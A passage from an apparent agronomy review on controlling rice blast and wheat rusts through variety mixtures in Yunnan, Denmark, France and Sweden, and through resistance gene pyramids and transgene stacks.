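In 1998 farmers interplanted all the rice fields in five townships of Shiping County, a total of 812 hectares. The next year they interplanted 3,342 hectares in ten townships, half of them in Jianshui County. Each of the four combinations they used paired a glutinous variety, Huangkenuo or Zinuo, with a hybrid, Shanyou 63 or Shanyou 22. They added the glutinous rows to the normal hybrid crop, so the hybrid plants stood as close together as in a pure stand. In 1999 some farmers planted six hybrid rows between glutinous rows instead of four.

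The researchers measured disease at 15 sites in 1998 and 30 in 1999. At each site they divided a field into three plots of 100 to 450 square meters. One plot contained the most common local mixture, and the other two contained its components grown alone. They scored blast by the percentage of panicle branches it had killed.

In 1998 blast on the glutinous varieties was 94 to 99 percent less severe in the mixtures than in monoculture, and the 1999 results were similar. The hybrids had 1 to 25 percent less blast in 1998 and 59 percent less on average in 1999. The reductions on the hybrids saved few panicles, because blast killed less than 6 percent of their panicle branches even in monoculture. Rice Today, IRRI's magazine, repeats the *Nature* paper's headline figures of 94 percent less severe blast on glutinous rice and an 89 percent higher yield.

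Farmers sprayed the mixed fields once against panicle blast in 1998, and the researchers reported that the area needed no foliar fungicide in 1999. They cautioned that this might not be possible every season. Some farms may have needed fungicide even in 1999, since adopters of the method told interviewers that they sprayed once that year on average, compared with three times for non-adopters.

### The gain for the whole field

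The 89 percent increase applies only to the glutinous rice, which occupied at most one row in five. Across the four combinations, the mixtures produced about 0.86 tons per hectare more grain than the hybrids grown alone. If the hybrids yielded the same in both, all of this extra grain was glutinous. In monoculture, the same number of glutinous plants would have produced about 0.45 tons (0.86 divided by 1.89). The 89 percent increase therefore added about 0.4 tons per hectare, or 5 percent of a hybrid crop of 8.6 tons. The other 0.45 tons came from fitting extra rows into the field.

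Agronomists compare mixtures with pure stands using the land equivalent ratio, the area of pure stands needed to produce as much of each crop as one hectare of the mixture. Song (2024), in *Rice blast control drives yield benefits from variety mixture in rice*, combined results from 38 publications. Where the pure stands had no blast, a hectare of mixture produced 92 percent as much hybrid rice and 16 percent as much glutinous rice as a hectare of each grown alone, a ratio of 1.08. The glutinous figure rose to 30 percent where blast infected the whole glutinous pure stand. With a healthy hybrid, the ratio would then be 1.22, so much of the advantage depends on blast being present. Fang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control*, compared ways of planting a hybrid with a glutinous rice and recommended an interplanting pattern for its good blast control,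 high yield and good returns.

The two kinds of rice do not seem to gain much by using different resources. In a field experiment at Gejiu, in Yunnan, *Genetic diversity for sustainable rice blast management in China* found that differences in resource use hardly raised the productivity of the land. The hybrids did help keep the tall glutinous plants from falling over.

### Harvest, price and extension work

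The glutinous rice ripened about two weeks after the hybrid. Farmers who cut rice by hand could harvest each crop when it was ripe, keep the grain separate and sell the glutinous rice at its higher price. A typical farm had only 0.16 hectares of rice, so the extra work was manageable.

In July 2000 the economist I. M. Revilla and colleagues interviewed 104 farmers who had adopted the method and 30 who had not, for a study in the volume by Mew and colleagues. Adopters spent $10.50 per hectare on fungicides in 1999, and the others spent $42.92. Planting and harvesting the two crops separately took 17.1 more days of work per hectare, worth about $39. After this cost, adopters earned about $320 more per hectare.

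Mixing probably did not cause all of that difference. The adopters' own net returns had risen by only $162 per hectare since 1996, the year before the project began. The 2009 thesis found that contact with extension workers, the government's farm advisers, made farmers more likely to adopt the method and was also associated with more output from the same inputs. Some of the adopters' advantage may have come from better advice.

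The survey's estimate of the yield gain is also doubtful. It put combined yields at 10.4 tons per hectare for adopters and 9.7 for nonadopters, a gain of 7 percent. The 9.7 tons appears to be the sum of nonadopters' yields of hybrid rice (8.6 tons) and glutinous rice (1.1 tons). Adding the two yields makes sense for adopters, who grew both on the same hectare, but not for farmers who grew them in separate fields. Adopters reported 1.8 tons per hectare more than nonadopters did for hybrid rice alone, about twice the gain in the experiment's plots.

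The government promoted the method vigorously. Researchers first sought the support of county officials. They then trained technicians, who held village meetings where skilled farmers demonstrated the planting. Local cable television showed clips about the method during commercial breaks in popular programs. In Honghe Prefecture, which includes Shiping and Jianshui, 25,362 farmers attended training courses in 2000.

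By that year the interplanted area had reached 42,500 hectares in 40 counties, about 5 percent of Yunnan's rice land. Nine other provinces agreed to hold demonstrations. Rice Today reported that the method was changing Yunnan's rice landscape and had spread to other provinces.

Wider adoption also threatened the price premium. Adopters received $487 a ton for glutinous rice in 1996 but only $346 in 1999, as production increased. Revilla and colleagues calculated that if glutinous rice fell to the price of hybrid rice, the gain from interplanting would shrink to about $142 per hectare. They expected the falling price to limit the method's spread unless the province found buyers elsewhere.

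### What the experiment could not separate

The monoculture plots were small and lay among mixed fields. Spore drift between plots and the lack of diseased monocultures nearby therefore probably made the experiment understate the effect of mixing on blast in glutinous rice. Each combination of varieties had only three to five sites per county and year, but the effect on glutinous rice was large enough to be clear.

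The researchers also concluded that diversification can work very well over a large area. They could not determine how much the size of the area contributed, because they had no comparable townships where farmers grew only monocultures. Blast on the hybrids fell more in 1999, when the mixed area was four times as large as the year before, but the weather was also different and half the sites were in a county that had not taken part in 1998.

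The tall glutinous plants also stayed drier among the shorter hybrids than in pure stands. Zhu and colleagues recorded 100 percent humidity at the height of the glutinous panicles on an average of 20 mornings in pure stands and 2.2 in mixtures. Dew covered 84 percent of the glutinous leaf area in pure stands and 36 percent in mixtures. The researchers considered the drier leaves a substantial part of the explanation for the reduced blast.

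Dilution could also have produced most of the effect. Suppose a quarter of the spores from a glutinous plant landed back on that plant and the rest scattered at random over a field with one glutinous row in five. The autoinfection formula used earlier then predicts 94 percent less disease after three cycles. A useful test would be to surround the glutinous rows with a short rice that is just as susceptible to blast, which would keep the drier canopy but remove the protection from resistant neighbors.

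The strong contrast between the two kinds of rice limits how far the result applies. Very susceptible plants were a small minority among resistant ones, which is close to the best case for a mixture. A farmer who only wanted to avoid blast could have planted only hybrids, so the main achievement was to make glutinous rice profitable on land that would otherwise have grown hybrids alone. Two modern varieties with similar partial resistance would probably gain much less from mixing. Some pairs that seemed promising failed to control blast, according to a summary of the *Nature* paper by ECHOcommunity, a resource for agricultural development workers.

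The method also depends on the hybrids remaining resistant. If a new race of blast overcame their resistance genes, it could multiply on four-fifths of the plants. The project screened 208 varieties, partly with DNA markers related to resistance genes, and chose 20 for further mixture trials.

On mechanized farms, a combine would cut both kinds of rice at once, when the hybrid was overripe or the glutinous rice unripe, and the mixed grain would lose the glutinous premium. PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, pointed out that farmers in the US Pacific Northwest avoid this problem by choosing wheats that they can harvest and sell together. Higher wages would also be an obstacle. If the other figures in Revilla's survey stayed the same, the extra labor would cancel the whole gain at a wage of about $21 a day, compared with the survey's assumption of about $2.30.

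### Later trials

Trials by other groups also found that mixtures reduced blast, though most found a smaller effect. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* retested one of the original pairs, Huangkenuo and Shanyou 63. Interplanting reduced the share of Huangkenuo panicles with blast from 22 to 9 percent and lowered a disease index by 69 percent. The small reduction on Shanyou 63 was not statistically significant.

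In the 1,255 disease observations that Song analyzed, mixing reduced the odds of blast by 80 percent in glutinous rice and by 34 percent in hybrids. Odds are the ratio of diseased to healthy plants. If half the glutinous plants in a pure stand had blast, an 80 percent reduction in the odds would mean about 17 percent had it in a mixture. Fungicide reduced disease further in mixtures, so the two methods can be combined. Heavy nitrogen fertilizer made the hybrids much more susceptible but did not change how well mixing worked.

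The proportion of susceptible plants matters outside China as well. In *Two‐component cultivar mixtures reduce rice blast epidemics in an upland agrosystem*, Ramanantsoanirina, Dusserre and colleagues tested mixtures of a susceptible and a resistant rice in the highlands of Madagascar. Mixtures with one susceptible plant in six controlled blast better than those with equal shares of the two, so a farmer who wants mainly the susceptible variety gets the least protection for it.

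### The Yuanyang terraces

Farmers on the Yuanyang terraces, also in Yunnan, have grown the two main subspecies of rice, indica and japonica, side by side for centuries. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus*, studied 214 samples of blast collected there between 2009 and 2013. One genetic group accounted for 92 percent of the samples from japonica, while 94 percent of those from indica belonged to other groups. Japonica covered only about 2 percent of the rice land, yet the more numerous indica strains had not displaced the strains on japonica.

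Differences in the plants' defenses seem to keep the indica and japonica strains of the fungus apart. Liao and colleagues looked for 19 major resistance genes and found seven and eight in the two leading indica varieties, compared with two and three in the leading japonica varieties. The japonica varieties instead had stronger general defenses, which do not depend on recognizing a particular race. To overcome these defenses, the fungus seems to need many of the proteins it releases into the plant to aid infection, but indica resistance genes recognize a number of the same proteins. The japonica strains had an average of 11.9 of the 14 recognizable proteins tested, while the indica strains had 6.5.

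In greenhouse tests, blast strains from japonica rice could rarely infect indica rice. Most strains from indica could infect both subspecies, but they did less well on japonica. Such a disadvantage can hold back a complex race in a mixture, because the changes that let a strain escape recognition on one variety make it weaker on the other.

Liao and colleagues suggest that the same specialization explains part of the success in Shiping, where Huangkenuo was a japonica rice and the hybrids were indica, but they did not test blast from those fields. Blast declined about as much on Zinuo as on Huangkenuo, and a glutinous rice called Zi Nuo was apparently one of the indica varieties in the greenhouse tests. If Zinuo and Zi Nuo are the same variety, a difference between subspecies cannot explain the decline on Zinuo.

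A later study of the terraces, *Coevolution with spatially structured rice landraces maintains multiple*, found less specialization. The genetic divisions in the fungus did not match those in the rice, and the strains tended to be generalists, able to infect a range of landraces. Strains may therefore specialize on a subspecies without specializing on individual landraces within it.

The landraces on the terraces rarely suffer severe losses from disease, while commercial varieties there are clearly susceptible. INRAE's *Genetic diversity* reports that the farmers grow almost 200 types of rice. *Extensive immune receptor repertoire diversity in disease-resistant rice landraces* (Ortiz, Kroj and Jones, 2024) compared nine landraces with eleven modern varieties and found great diversity in the landraces' immune receptors, the proteins that most major resistance genes encode. *Genome Sequencing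 of Rice Landraces from the Yuanyang Terraces*, which covers 353 samples of 91 landraces, found that selection in modern varieties has reduced diversity in immunity genes. These findings make it plausible that diversity protects the terraces, but each landrace may also resist blast well on its own. None of these studies compared the terraces with similar ones planted with a single variety.

### Present use

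The area that farmers in Yunnan still interplant is uncertain. The project had aimed for 200,000 hectares by 2003, but Revilla and colleagues assumed a peak of 100,000 and expected new pest problems to make the method obsolete by about 2007. The United Nations' *Method 1 Intercropping of two rice varieties* still presents the method as a model for other places but doesn't give a current area. Song told an FAO forum that farmers in China have used rice mixtures since 1990 and that most of the research is in Chinese, Japanese and Brazilian publications, which may make the practice look rarer to English-speaking readers than it is.

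## Yield, stability and disease control in variety mixtures across trials

Most mixture trials have combined modern varieties that farmers might grow anyway, which leaves less room for improvement than there was with Yunnan's glutinous rice. Mixtures in these trials typically yield 2 to 4 percent more than the average of their components and have perhaps a quarter less disease, though results vary widely.

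### The meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools many separate trials to estimate an average effect. Kiær, Skovgaard and Østergård (2009) studied yield in wheat and barley, as summarized in the European Commission's *Single-impact fiche*. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2012) studied yellow rust of wheat, according to the Commission's *Intercropping*. Separate Commission summaries cover a meta-analysis of wheat by Borg, Kiær and colleagues (2018) and a study of a wider range of crops by Reiss and Drinkwater (2018).

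| Meta-analysis | Sample | Compared with | Average result for mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiær and colleagues | 26 papers, wheat and barley | average of the components | at least 2.7 percent more yield |
| Huang, Sun and colleagues | 11 papers, wheat | pure stands | 28 percent less yellow rust |
| Borg and colleagues | 32 papers, wheat | weighted average of the components | 3.5 percent more yield |
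| Reiss and Drinkwater | 91 papers, annual food crops except rice | average of the components | 2.2 percent more yield, steadier over time but not across sites |

The three yield figures are close but not independent, since the meta-analyses must have used some of the same trials. Each also has its own bias. Kiær and colleagues left out papers only about plant disease, which may have removed some of the trials where mixing helps most. Reiss and Drinkwater gave every result equal weight because few papers reported how much yields varied, so a small, noisy trial counted as much as a large one.

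Borg and colleagues found a yield gain of 6.2 percent where disease was severe, but in more than half of those studies researchers had applied the spores themselves. Where fungicide kept disease low, the gain was 2.6 percent and not quite statistically significant. A farmer who sprays on time can therefore expect a small benefit, if any.

In a larger collection of 103 field studies, which includes rice and Chinese-language trials, the average yield gain was 3.8 percent. Rice gained 16 percent, maize 8.5, wheat 4.1 and barley only 0.9. Mixtures beat the average of their components in 65 percent of 2,539 comparisons. Results also varied widely in the older data, where Kiær and colleagues recorded effects from a 30 percent loss to a doubling of yield.

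In the same 103 studies, mixing lowered a disease index by 52 percent for rice blast, 32 percent for wheat rusts and 11 percent for wheat powdery mildew. The mildew figure is surprising, because mildew has all five traits that Garrett and Mundt thought favorable to mixtures. Perhaps many of the mildew trials used varieties whose resistance genes were too similar or had already failed.

Septoria tritici blotch usually responds less to variety mixtures than the rusts do, but M’Barek, Karisto and colleagues (2020), in *Improved control of Septoria tritici blotch in durum wheat using cultivar mixtures*, got better control by combining varieties with contrasting resistance. Kristoffersen and colleagues (2020) analyzed 19 years of variety trials to measure the effect of mixtures in winter wheat. Farmers Weekly reports that, in Danish research, blends with complementary genetics reduced fungicide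 use without loss of yield.

### The average component and the best one

Researchers compare a mixture's yield with the average yield of its component varieties grown alone, weighted by their shares, because that is what the mixture would yield if the varieties had no effect on one another. Any yield above this average, called overyielding, is the effect of mixing. Overyielding is of scientific interest, but a farmer wants to know whether the mixture will yield more than the variety they would otherwise have sown.

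Mixing varieties makes most sense when they yield nearly the same amount grown alone. Suppose three wheats yield 10, 9 and 8 tons per hectare on their own. A mixture that yields 3 percent more than their average would produce 9.27 tons, so a farmer who already grows the best wheat would lose 0.73 tons per hectare by switching. The mixture would need a gain of more than 11 percent to beat that wheat. If the three wheats instead yielded 9.2, 9.0 and 8.8 tons, a 3 percent gain would be enough for the mixture to outyield all of them.

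The choice also changes if nobody knows before sowing which wheat will be best. Suppose the yields are again 10, 9 and 8 tons, but the varieties' ranking changes from year to year with the weather and disease. A farmer who picks one at random gets 9 tons on average, and 8 in a bad year. The mixture gives 9.27 every year. Variety trials help farmers predict which variety will do best, so let *p* be the chance of picking it, with the other two equally likely otherwise. The expected yield is then 10*p* + 8.5(1 − *p*), which exceeds 9.27 only if the farmer picks the best variety more than about 51 percent of the time.

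Sowing the three wheats in separate fields would also protect the farmer from a bad choice, and would average 9 tons. Mixing them adds only 0.27 tons to that, plus any disease protection that larger separate blocks do not give. But the mixture needs only one seed lot per field and one bin at harvest.

Some trials have also compared mixtures with the best pure stand. *Increased yield stability of field-grown winter barley (Hordeum vulgare L.) varietal mixtures* tested three-way mixtures at three sites, with and without fungicide, and found that they yielded about as much as the best varieties grown alone. This is a stronger result than a gain over the average, because a farmer can't be certain which variety is best until after the harvest.

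### Stability from year to year

The yield of a mixture should vary less from year to year than that of a single variety, because the good and bad years of its components partly offset each other. If three varieties were equally variable and their yields were uncorrelated, an equal mixture would have a standard deviation 42 percent lower than any of them. But a drought hurts all the varieties in a field, so their yields tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.7 between the yields of any two varieties, the reduction is only about 11 percent, before counting any effect of the plants on one another.

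Su, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Cultivar mixtures increase stability and productivity over time through asynchrony and complementarity*, grew maize mixtures for seven years in Gansu, in northwest China. The mixtures yielded more, and their yields varied less from year to year. Su and colleagues attribute this partly to asynchrony, meaning that different varieties did well in different years, and partly to plants adjusting their growth to their neighbors. *Crop cultivar mixtures stabilize productivity*, also on maize, notes that the effect of mixtures on year-to-year stability has been positive in some experiments and neutral or negative in others.

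Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure stability. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average yield. It tends to fall as yields rise, so a mixture can look steadier just because it yields more. In the collection of 103 studies, mixtures with more varieties were still steadier over time after a correction for this, but not between sites. Even over time, the number of varieties explained only about 0.5 percent of the differences in stability. The evidence that mixtures are more stable is therefore real but weaker than advocates often suggest.

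For *Sortblandningars möjligheter och hinder i den svenska livsmedels- och foderindustrin*, Rundqvist and Hartman (2026) interviewed farmers and companies throughout the Swedish grain trade. Growers who had tried mixtures and kept using them named steadier harvests as the main advantage, especially on fields with several soil types or in areas prone to early summer drought or winter damage. This does not necessarily contradict the trials, which compared whole sites and could not show how mixtures perform across different soils within one field.

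Stability may matter for grain quality too, since a baker who has to adjust the dough for every delivery might prefer steadier flour even if it is no better on average. In *Multi trait assessment of wheat variety mixtures performance and stability*, Swiss researchers grew eight wheats alone and in all 28 possible pairs. The pairs generally did better than the pure stands across five measures of yield and quality, and their quality varied less. They also scored higher on a test of protein quality for baking. *Cultivar mixtures stabilize wheat baking quality rather than improve it*, a study of eight Swiss wheats in eight combinations of year and site, reached the more cautious conclusion given in its title.

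### Choosing the components

To control disease, the varieties in a mixture need different resistance genes that work against the local races. Borg and colleagues found that differences in resistance between varieties clearly raised yield only when the disease concerned was seriously affecting the plots. A mixture designed to control yellow rust will do little where the main problem is Septoria.

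The varieties also have to ripen together and suit the same buyer, but matching their heights is less important. Mixtures of tall and short wheats gained 3.8 percent in yield, significantly more than mixtures designed without considering height, and some Swedish farmers hope that short plants will keep tall ones from falling over. In Reiss and Drinkwater's data, mixtures planned for both disease resistance and physical traits did better than those planned for only one. Mixtures of more than three varieties also gained more. In another set of wheat trials, increasing the number of varieties from two to eight did not change average yield or disease but made both less variable.

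Denmark has turned some of this into official criteria. According to Rundqvist and Hartman, every variety in an approved mixture must by itself have strong resistance to the fungal diseases scored in official trials. Approval lasts one season, so a variety drops out soon after its resistance fails. These rules resemble the clean-crop approach to multilines. Low disease in Danish mixtures is therefore weak evidence that mixing reduces disease, because each component would probably have stayed fairly healthy alone.

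These rules do not predict which varieties will yield well together. Plant breeders distinguish between general mixing ability, which is what a variety tends to add to any mixture, and specific mixing ability, which is the extra gain or loss from a particular combination. Suppose two-way mixtures average 9 tons per hectare, variety A usually adds 0.2 tons and variety B usually adds 0.1. The expected yield of A with B is 9.3 tons. If the mixture yields 9.1 tons, its specific mixing ability is −0.2 tons.

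The distinction between general and specific mixing ability determines how much testing a breeder has to do. Twenty varieties make 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three. If general mixing ability accounts for most of the differences, a breeder can try each variety in a few mixtures and predict the rest. If specific mixing ability dominates, the breeder has to test the actual combinations.

The evidence is mixed on how well a mixture's yield can be predicted from its component varieties. Forst points out that farmers often mix the varieties that did best alone, although a mixture's yield does not necessarily follow the average of its components. *Wheat variety mixtures enhance yield stability and result in pronounced overyielding* (Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-year trial in Germany in which the components' average yield and their general mixing ability both predicted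 a mixture's success well. The best combination gained 19.6 percent under low inputs, but this was the top result among many and is a poor guide to how a typical mixture would perform.

A mixture can yield less than expected when the plants that compete best are not those that yield best. A tall, leafy wheat may shade its neighbors yet turn less of the light it captures into grain. Breeders have selected modern varieties for how well they perform beside identical plants, so they have had little reason to notice such effects.

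Relatedness further complicates the choice of varieties. *Neighbor Relatedness Contributes to Improvement in Grain Yields in Rice Cultivar Mixtures* found that close kinship between two rice varieties could raise the yield of the pair, but disease control requires varieties that differ in resistance. A breeder could in principle get both by mixing close relatives with different resistance genes, which is nearly a multiline. According to the paper, there is still no effective way to select components in advance.

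Some trials have found little benefit from mixtures. Lazzaro (2018) tested wheat mixtures in Italy and found no consistent effect on yield, weeds or grain quality individually, although mixtures of six and twelve varieties tended to rank higher when all three were considered together. *Volatile-mediated plant interactions* also cites studies in which mixtures had little or no advantage over single varieties.

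### Present use in Denmark, France and the United States

Danish farmers sowed mixtures on about 30 percent of their wheat land in 2023 and about 45 percent in autumn 2025, according to trade association figures that Rundqvist and Hartman cite. In the 1990s, Denmark's mixtures were of feed barley. Most Danish barley is now grown for malting, and the increase in mixtures has been in winter wheat.

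Danish farmers grow variety mixtures mainly because most of their winter wheat is fed to pigs, and the variety hardly matters for feed. Akkerwijzer's *Bijna twintig procent Deense telers zaait mix van wintertarwe rassen*, written when the share of mixtures was near 20 percent, reports that 90 percent of Danish winter wheat went to pig feed. Limits on nitrogen fertilizer also make it hard to grow wheat with enough protein for bread, and farmers have lost several pesticides without replacements. Danish contacts told Rundqvist and Hartman that Kristoffersen's 2020 doctoral thesis had been decisive. It showed clear advantages for winter wheat mixtures and impressed farmers and advisers, and seed companies then had to meet the demand.

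The market strongly affects the use of mixtures in Sweden, where they are rare even though the seed rules are much the same as Denmark's. One seed company withdrew its wheat mixtures after sales declined. Many Swedish farmers aim for bread wheat, which sells to the widest range of buyers, and a pure lot can be worth more. Seed companies also have little time to blend and certify seed between harvest and autumn sowing. Yet much of the wheat that Swedish mills buy is a mixture, because grain merchants cannot keep every variety separate at harvest. The Absolut Company, which distills wheat into vodka, rewards growers for sowing mixtures, partly because it wants a more uniform raw material.

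Mixtures rose from 4.8 percent of the French bread wheat area in 2017 to 12.2 percent in 2020 (Orellana-Torrejon, 2021). *Mélanges de variétés de blé* (Enjalbert, 2025) gives 18.5 percent for 2024, with up to 40 percent in some départements, and describes "variety mixture" as now the country's most widely grown variety. Mixtures already led in 2018, when they covered 8.6 percent of the area and the leading single variety, Fructidor, covered 7.4 percent (FranceAgriMer, 2018). *Freins et leviers socio-économiques à la diffusion des mélanges variétaux* (Labarthe, Coléno and colleagues, 2018) still described adoption that year as fairly low and listed regulation among the main obstacles.

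The Danish and French figures do not list the resistance genes in the mixtures. The United States has no comparable national figure, but farmers in Oregon and elsewhere in the Pacific Northwest sow mixtures. American grain buyers generally trade wheat by class and grade, so a blend within one class, such as soft white, can sell like any single variety.

### Populations that keep evolving

The proportions of a variety mixture change when a farmer resows its grain. If three varieties produce seed in the ratio 10 to 9 to 8 and start with equal shares, their shares after five harvests are about 52, 31 and 17 percent. Growers who want a stable mixture therefore have to blend fresh seed.

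Breeders of evolving populations, such as the ten-parent wheat cross described earlier, rely on this change. The American agronomist Coit Suneson described the method in 1956. Such a population contains far more genetic combinations than a mixture of three or four varieties, and its plants can produce new combinations when they cross.

Natural selection favors plants that leave more seed, which may not be the plants a farmer would choose. A tall type that leaves 10 percent more seed than the rest would rise from 10 to about 22 percent of the population in ten generations, even if it gained that advantage by shading its neighbors and lowered the field's yield. Resistance increases only when disease is present. When a new race of the pathogen overcomes one resistance gene, a farmer who grows a mixture can leave out the failed variety the next year, but one who grows a population cannot remove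 the susceptible plants.

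## Distributing resistance genes within plants, across regions and over time

A variety mixture is one way to use two resistance genes, R1 and R2. Breeders can also combine both genes in the same plant (a pyramid), and neighboring farmers can divide them between fields (a mosaic). In a rotation, farmers grow a variety with R1 for one or more seasons, then one with R2, and later return to R1.

These arrangements differ in what a pathogen needs in order to spread. A spore can infect a pyramid only if it is virulent against both genes. In a mosaic, a spore virulent against R1 alone can multiply in the R1 fields but cannot infect the R2 fields. In a rotation, the descendants of such a spore can multiply while farmers grow R1, but must survive on other plants while farmers grow R2.

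Virulence can also reduce a pathogen's fitness. Zaffaroni, Rimbaud and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of pathogen reproduction system on the evolutionary and epidemiological control*, model this as a lower infection rate on plants that lack the matching resistance gene. The table gives the relative infection rates if each unneeded virulence reduces infection by 25 percent.

| Race of the pathogen | Plant with neither gene | Plant with R1 | Plant with R2 | Pyramid of R1 and R2 |
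|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Race 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Race 1,2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

On R1 plants, race 1,2 infects only three-quarters as well as race 1. On the pyramid it has no competition at all.

### The arithmetic of pyramids

The usual argument for pyramids is that two rare mutations hardly ever occur in the same spore. The American Phytopathological Society (APS) gives figures for barley mildew that indicate how rarely this would happen. A lesion releases about 10,000 spores a day, and a field with a tenth of its leaf area infected has about 100,000 lesions per square meter. One hectare therefore produces about 10<sup>13</sup> spores a day. If one spore in a million mutates to virulence for R1, that hectare produces about 10 million of these mutants daily.

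If virulence for R2 arises equally often and independently, one spore in a trillion has both mutations, and the hectare produces about ten double mutants a day. That is few for one field, because most spores never reach a leaf they can infect, but a region with thousands of infected hectares would produce tens of thousands a day.

Each further gene reduces the number by another factor of a million. A triple mutant would appear about once in 100,000 hectare-days, and a quintuple mutant about once in 10<sup>17</sup> hectare-days. Even if all the world's wheat, about 220 million hectares, were this badly diseased every day of the year, the first quintuple mutant would take more than a million years to appear.

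The calculation fails if the mutations can occur one at a time. Suppose farmers also grow a variety with R1 alone, and race 1 multiplies on it until nearly all the spores in the region belong to that race. A spore then needs only one more mutation to infect the pyramid, and the hectare produces 10 million suitable mutants a day instead of 10. The pyramid protects the crop little better than R2 would by itself.

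Combining resistance genes in one variety fails if a single mutation can defeat them both. French oilseed rape varieties combined *Rlm3* and *Rlm7*, two genes for resistance to blackleg. According to *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg*, a single change in one avirulence gene produced fungal strains able to overcome both.

Mundt, in *Probability of Mutation to Multiple Virulence and Durability of Resistance Gene Pyramids*, called the usual argument the "probabilities hypothesis" and disputed it for cereal rusts. In laboratory studies that used chemicals or radiation to cause mutations, strains with several new virulences were very common relative to strains with one. A crown rust strain exposed to ultraviolet light changed virulence on seven test varieties at once and then matched races found in Argentina and Israel. Mundt conceded that natural mutations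 might follow a different pattern.

His best evidence came from wheat leaf rust in Canada. Chris and Era, two wheats with both *Lr13* and *Lr34*, had stayed highly resistant since 1966 and 1972. Varieties with *Lr13* alone had failed by 1974, yet still covered 77 percent of the hard red spring wheat on the Canadian prairies in 1975 and 69 percent in 1987. Rust able to overcome *Lr13* must therefore have been abundant. For many years it needed only one more mutation to overcome Chris or Era, so the rarity of double mutants cannot explain why their resistance lasted.

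The explanation is probably *Lr34* itself, the partial-resistance gene that no known race has overcome. *Resistance Gene Pyramiding in Wheat (Triticum aestivum L.)* cites field trials in which leaf rust severity was 84.3 percent with *Lr13* alone, 23.8 percent with *Lr34* alone and 17.7 percent with both. *Lr34* provided most of the protection, although *Lr13* added some. Mundt accepted that breeders had achieved durable resistance by combining genes. He thought they might have succeeded because they found unusually good genes or combinations, or because strains with several virulences were less fit, rather than because such strains were unlikely to arise.

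### Pathogens that adapt in steps

*Adaptation of Globodera pallida to Individual Components Compromises the Durability* (Lechevalier, Esquibet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adaptation to one resistance helps potato cyst nematodes, tiny worms that feed on roots, overcome a pyramid. The researchers collected nematodes from a field near Saint-Malo, France, and reared separate lines for ten generations on potatoes with no resistance, one strong resistance, one weak resistance or both. Ten generations correspond to about ten years in a European field.

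All seven lines on the first three kinds of potato survived, but only two of the five on the pyramid did. Lechevalier and colleagues then put worms from the surviving lines on pyramided potatoes and measured how many developed into females, which form the egg-filled cysts. None of the worms reared on potatoes without resistance became females, compared with 4 percent of those adapted to the weak resistance alone, 27 percent of those adapted to the strong resistance alone and 46 percent of those reared on the pyramid.

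Growing the strong resistance alone had therefore given the nematodes more than half the ability they needed against the pyramid. Genome comparisons supported this, since many of the regions under selection on the strong resistance were also under selection on the pyramid. The order of release clearly mattered, although each result rests on two lines and neither resistance was a major gene of the kind that stops a rust completely.

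French wine growers can now plant vines with *Rpv1* or *Rpv3*, two resistance factors against downy mildew, or pyramided vines that carry both. Zaffaroni, Rimbaud and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological, evolutionary and economic outcomes*, simulated landscapes with different combinations of these vines and discussed them with the staff of a cooperative winery whose members grow nearly 2,000 hectares. Growing single-gene and pyramided vines in the same landscape put the durability of resistance at risk. Zaffaroni, Papaïx and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Single-Gene-Resistant and Pyramided Cultivars of Perennial Crops in Agricultural Landscapes*, conclude that growing the two together compromises the benefits of pyramiding in most production situations. A breeder who releases a pyramided variety therefore depends on competitors not to sell varieties that carry only one of its resistance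 genes.

### Five genes at one place in the genome

Large pyramids are difficult to assemble and keep through ordinary breeding. If five resistance genes lie on different chromosomes, only one in 32 offspring of a backcross inherits all of them. Jost, Outram and colleagues (2023), in *Plant and pathogen genomics*, therefore favor gene stacks, in which genetic engineers join several genes and insert them at one place in the genome. Half the offspring of a backcross then inherit the whole set.

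Luo, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *A five-transgene cassette confers broad-spectrum resistance to a fungal rust pathogen*, built such a stack against wheat stem rust. It combined four major genes (*Sr22*, *Sr35*, *Sr45* and *Sr50*) with *Sr55*, which gives adult plants partial resistance to several diseases. Of the 80 wheat plants they produced, three had complete copies of all five genes. Seedlings descended from these three resisted seven varied strains of the fungus.

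In field trials in Minnesota in 2018 and 2019, the researchers sprayed the plots with stem rust several times. The fungus produced no spores on the stacked wheat, while ordinary plants of the same variety were heavily infected. Wheat with *Sr22* or *Sr50* alone also did well, with average severities of 1 to 17 percent. The trials therefore showed that the stack protected the wheat, but gave little evidence of how much longer five genes would last than one.

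A strain from Sicily was a harder test because it could overcome *Sr35*, *Sr45* and *Sr50*, three of the stack's four major genes. The stacked seedlings still resisted it because of *Sr22*. In Europe, however, growing this wheat would amount to growing *Sr22* alone with some help from *Sr55*, and the fungus would need only one more virulence to defeat all the major genes. The stack's protection had therefore shrunk before any farmer grew it. The million-year calculation is weak because it is based on the number of genes and does not account for which races already exist.

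The same stack could be much more useful in Africa and the Middle East, where all five genes still worked against the Ug99 group of races. Luo and colleagues proposed designing stacks for the races in each region and replacing the stacks periodically, or putting two stacks in one variety.

Luo, Wang and colleagues have since combined the original stack with a second one containing *Sr13c*, *Sr21*, *Sr22*, *Sr26* and *Sr33*, as reported in *No Cost of Resistance in Wheat Gene Stack Lines* (2026). *Sr22* is in both stacks, so the ten inserted genes include nine different ones. The wheat was highly resistant in the field, and the genes remained stable and active after eight generations. In two seasons of trials without disease, they found no reproducible difference in performance between wheat with one stack, two stacks or none. This removes one practical objection to large pyramids, though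 their durability still has to be tested in farmers' fields. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where much of this work took place, is also developing stacks against stripe rust.

### Regional programs

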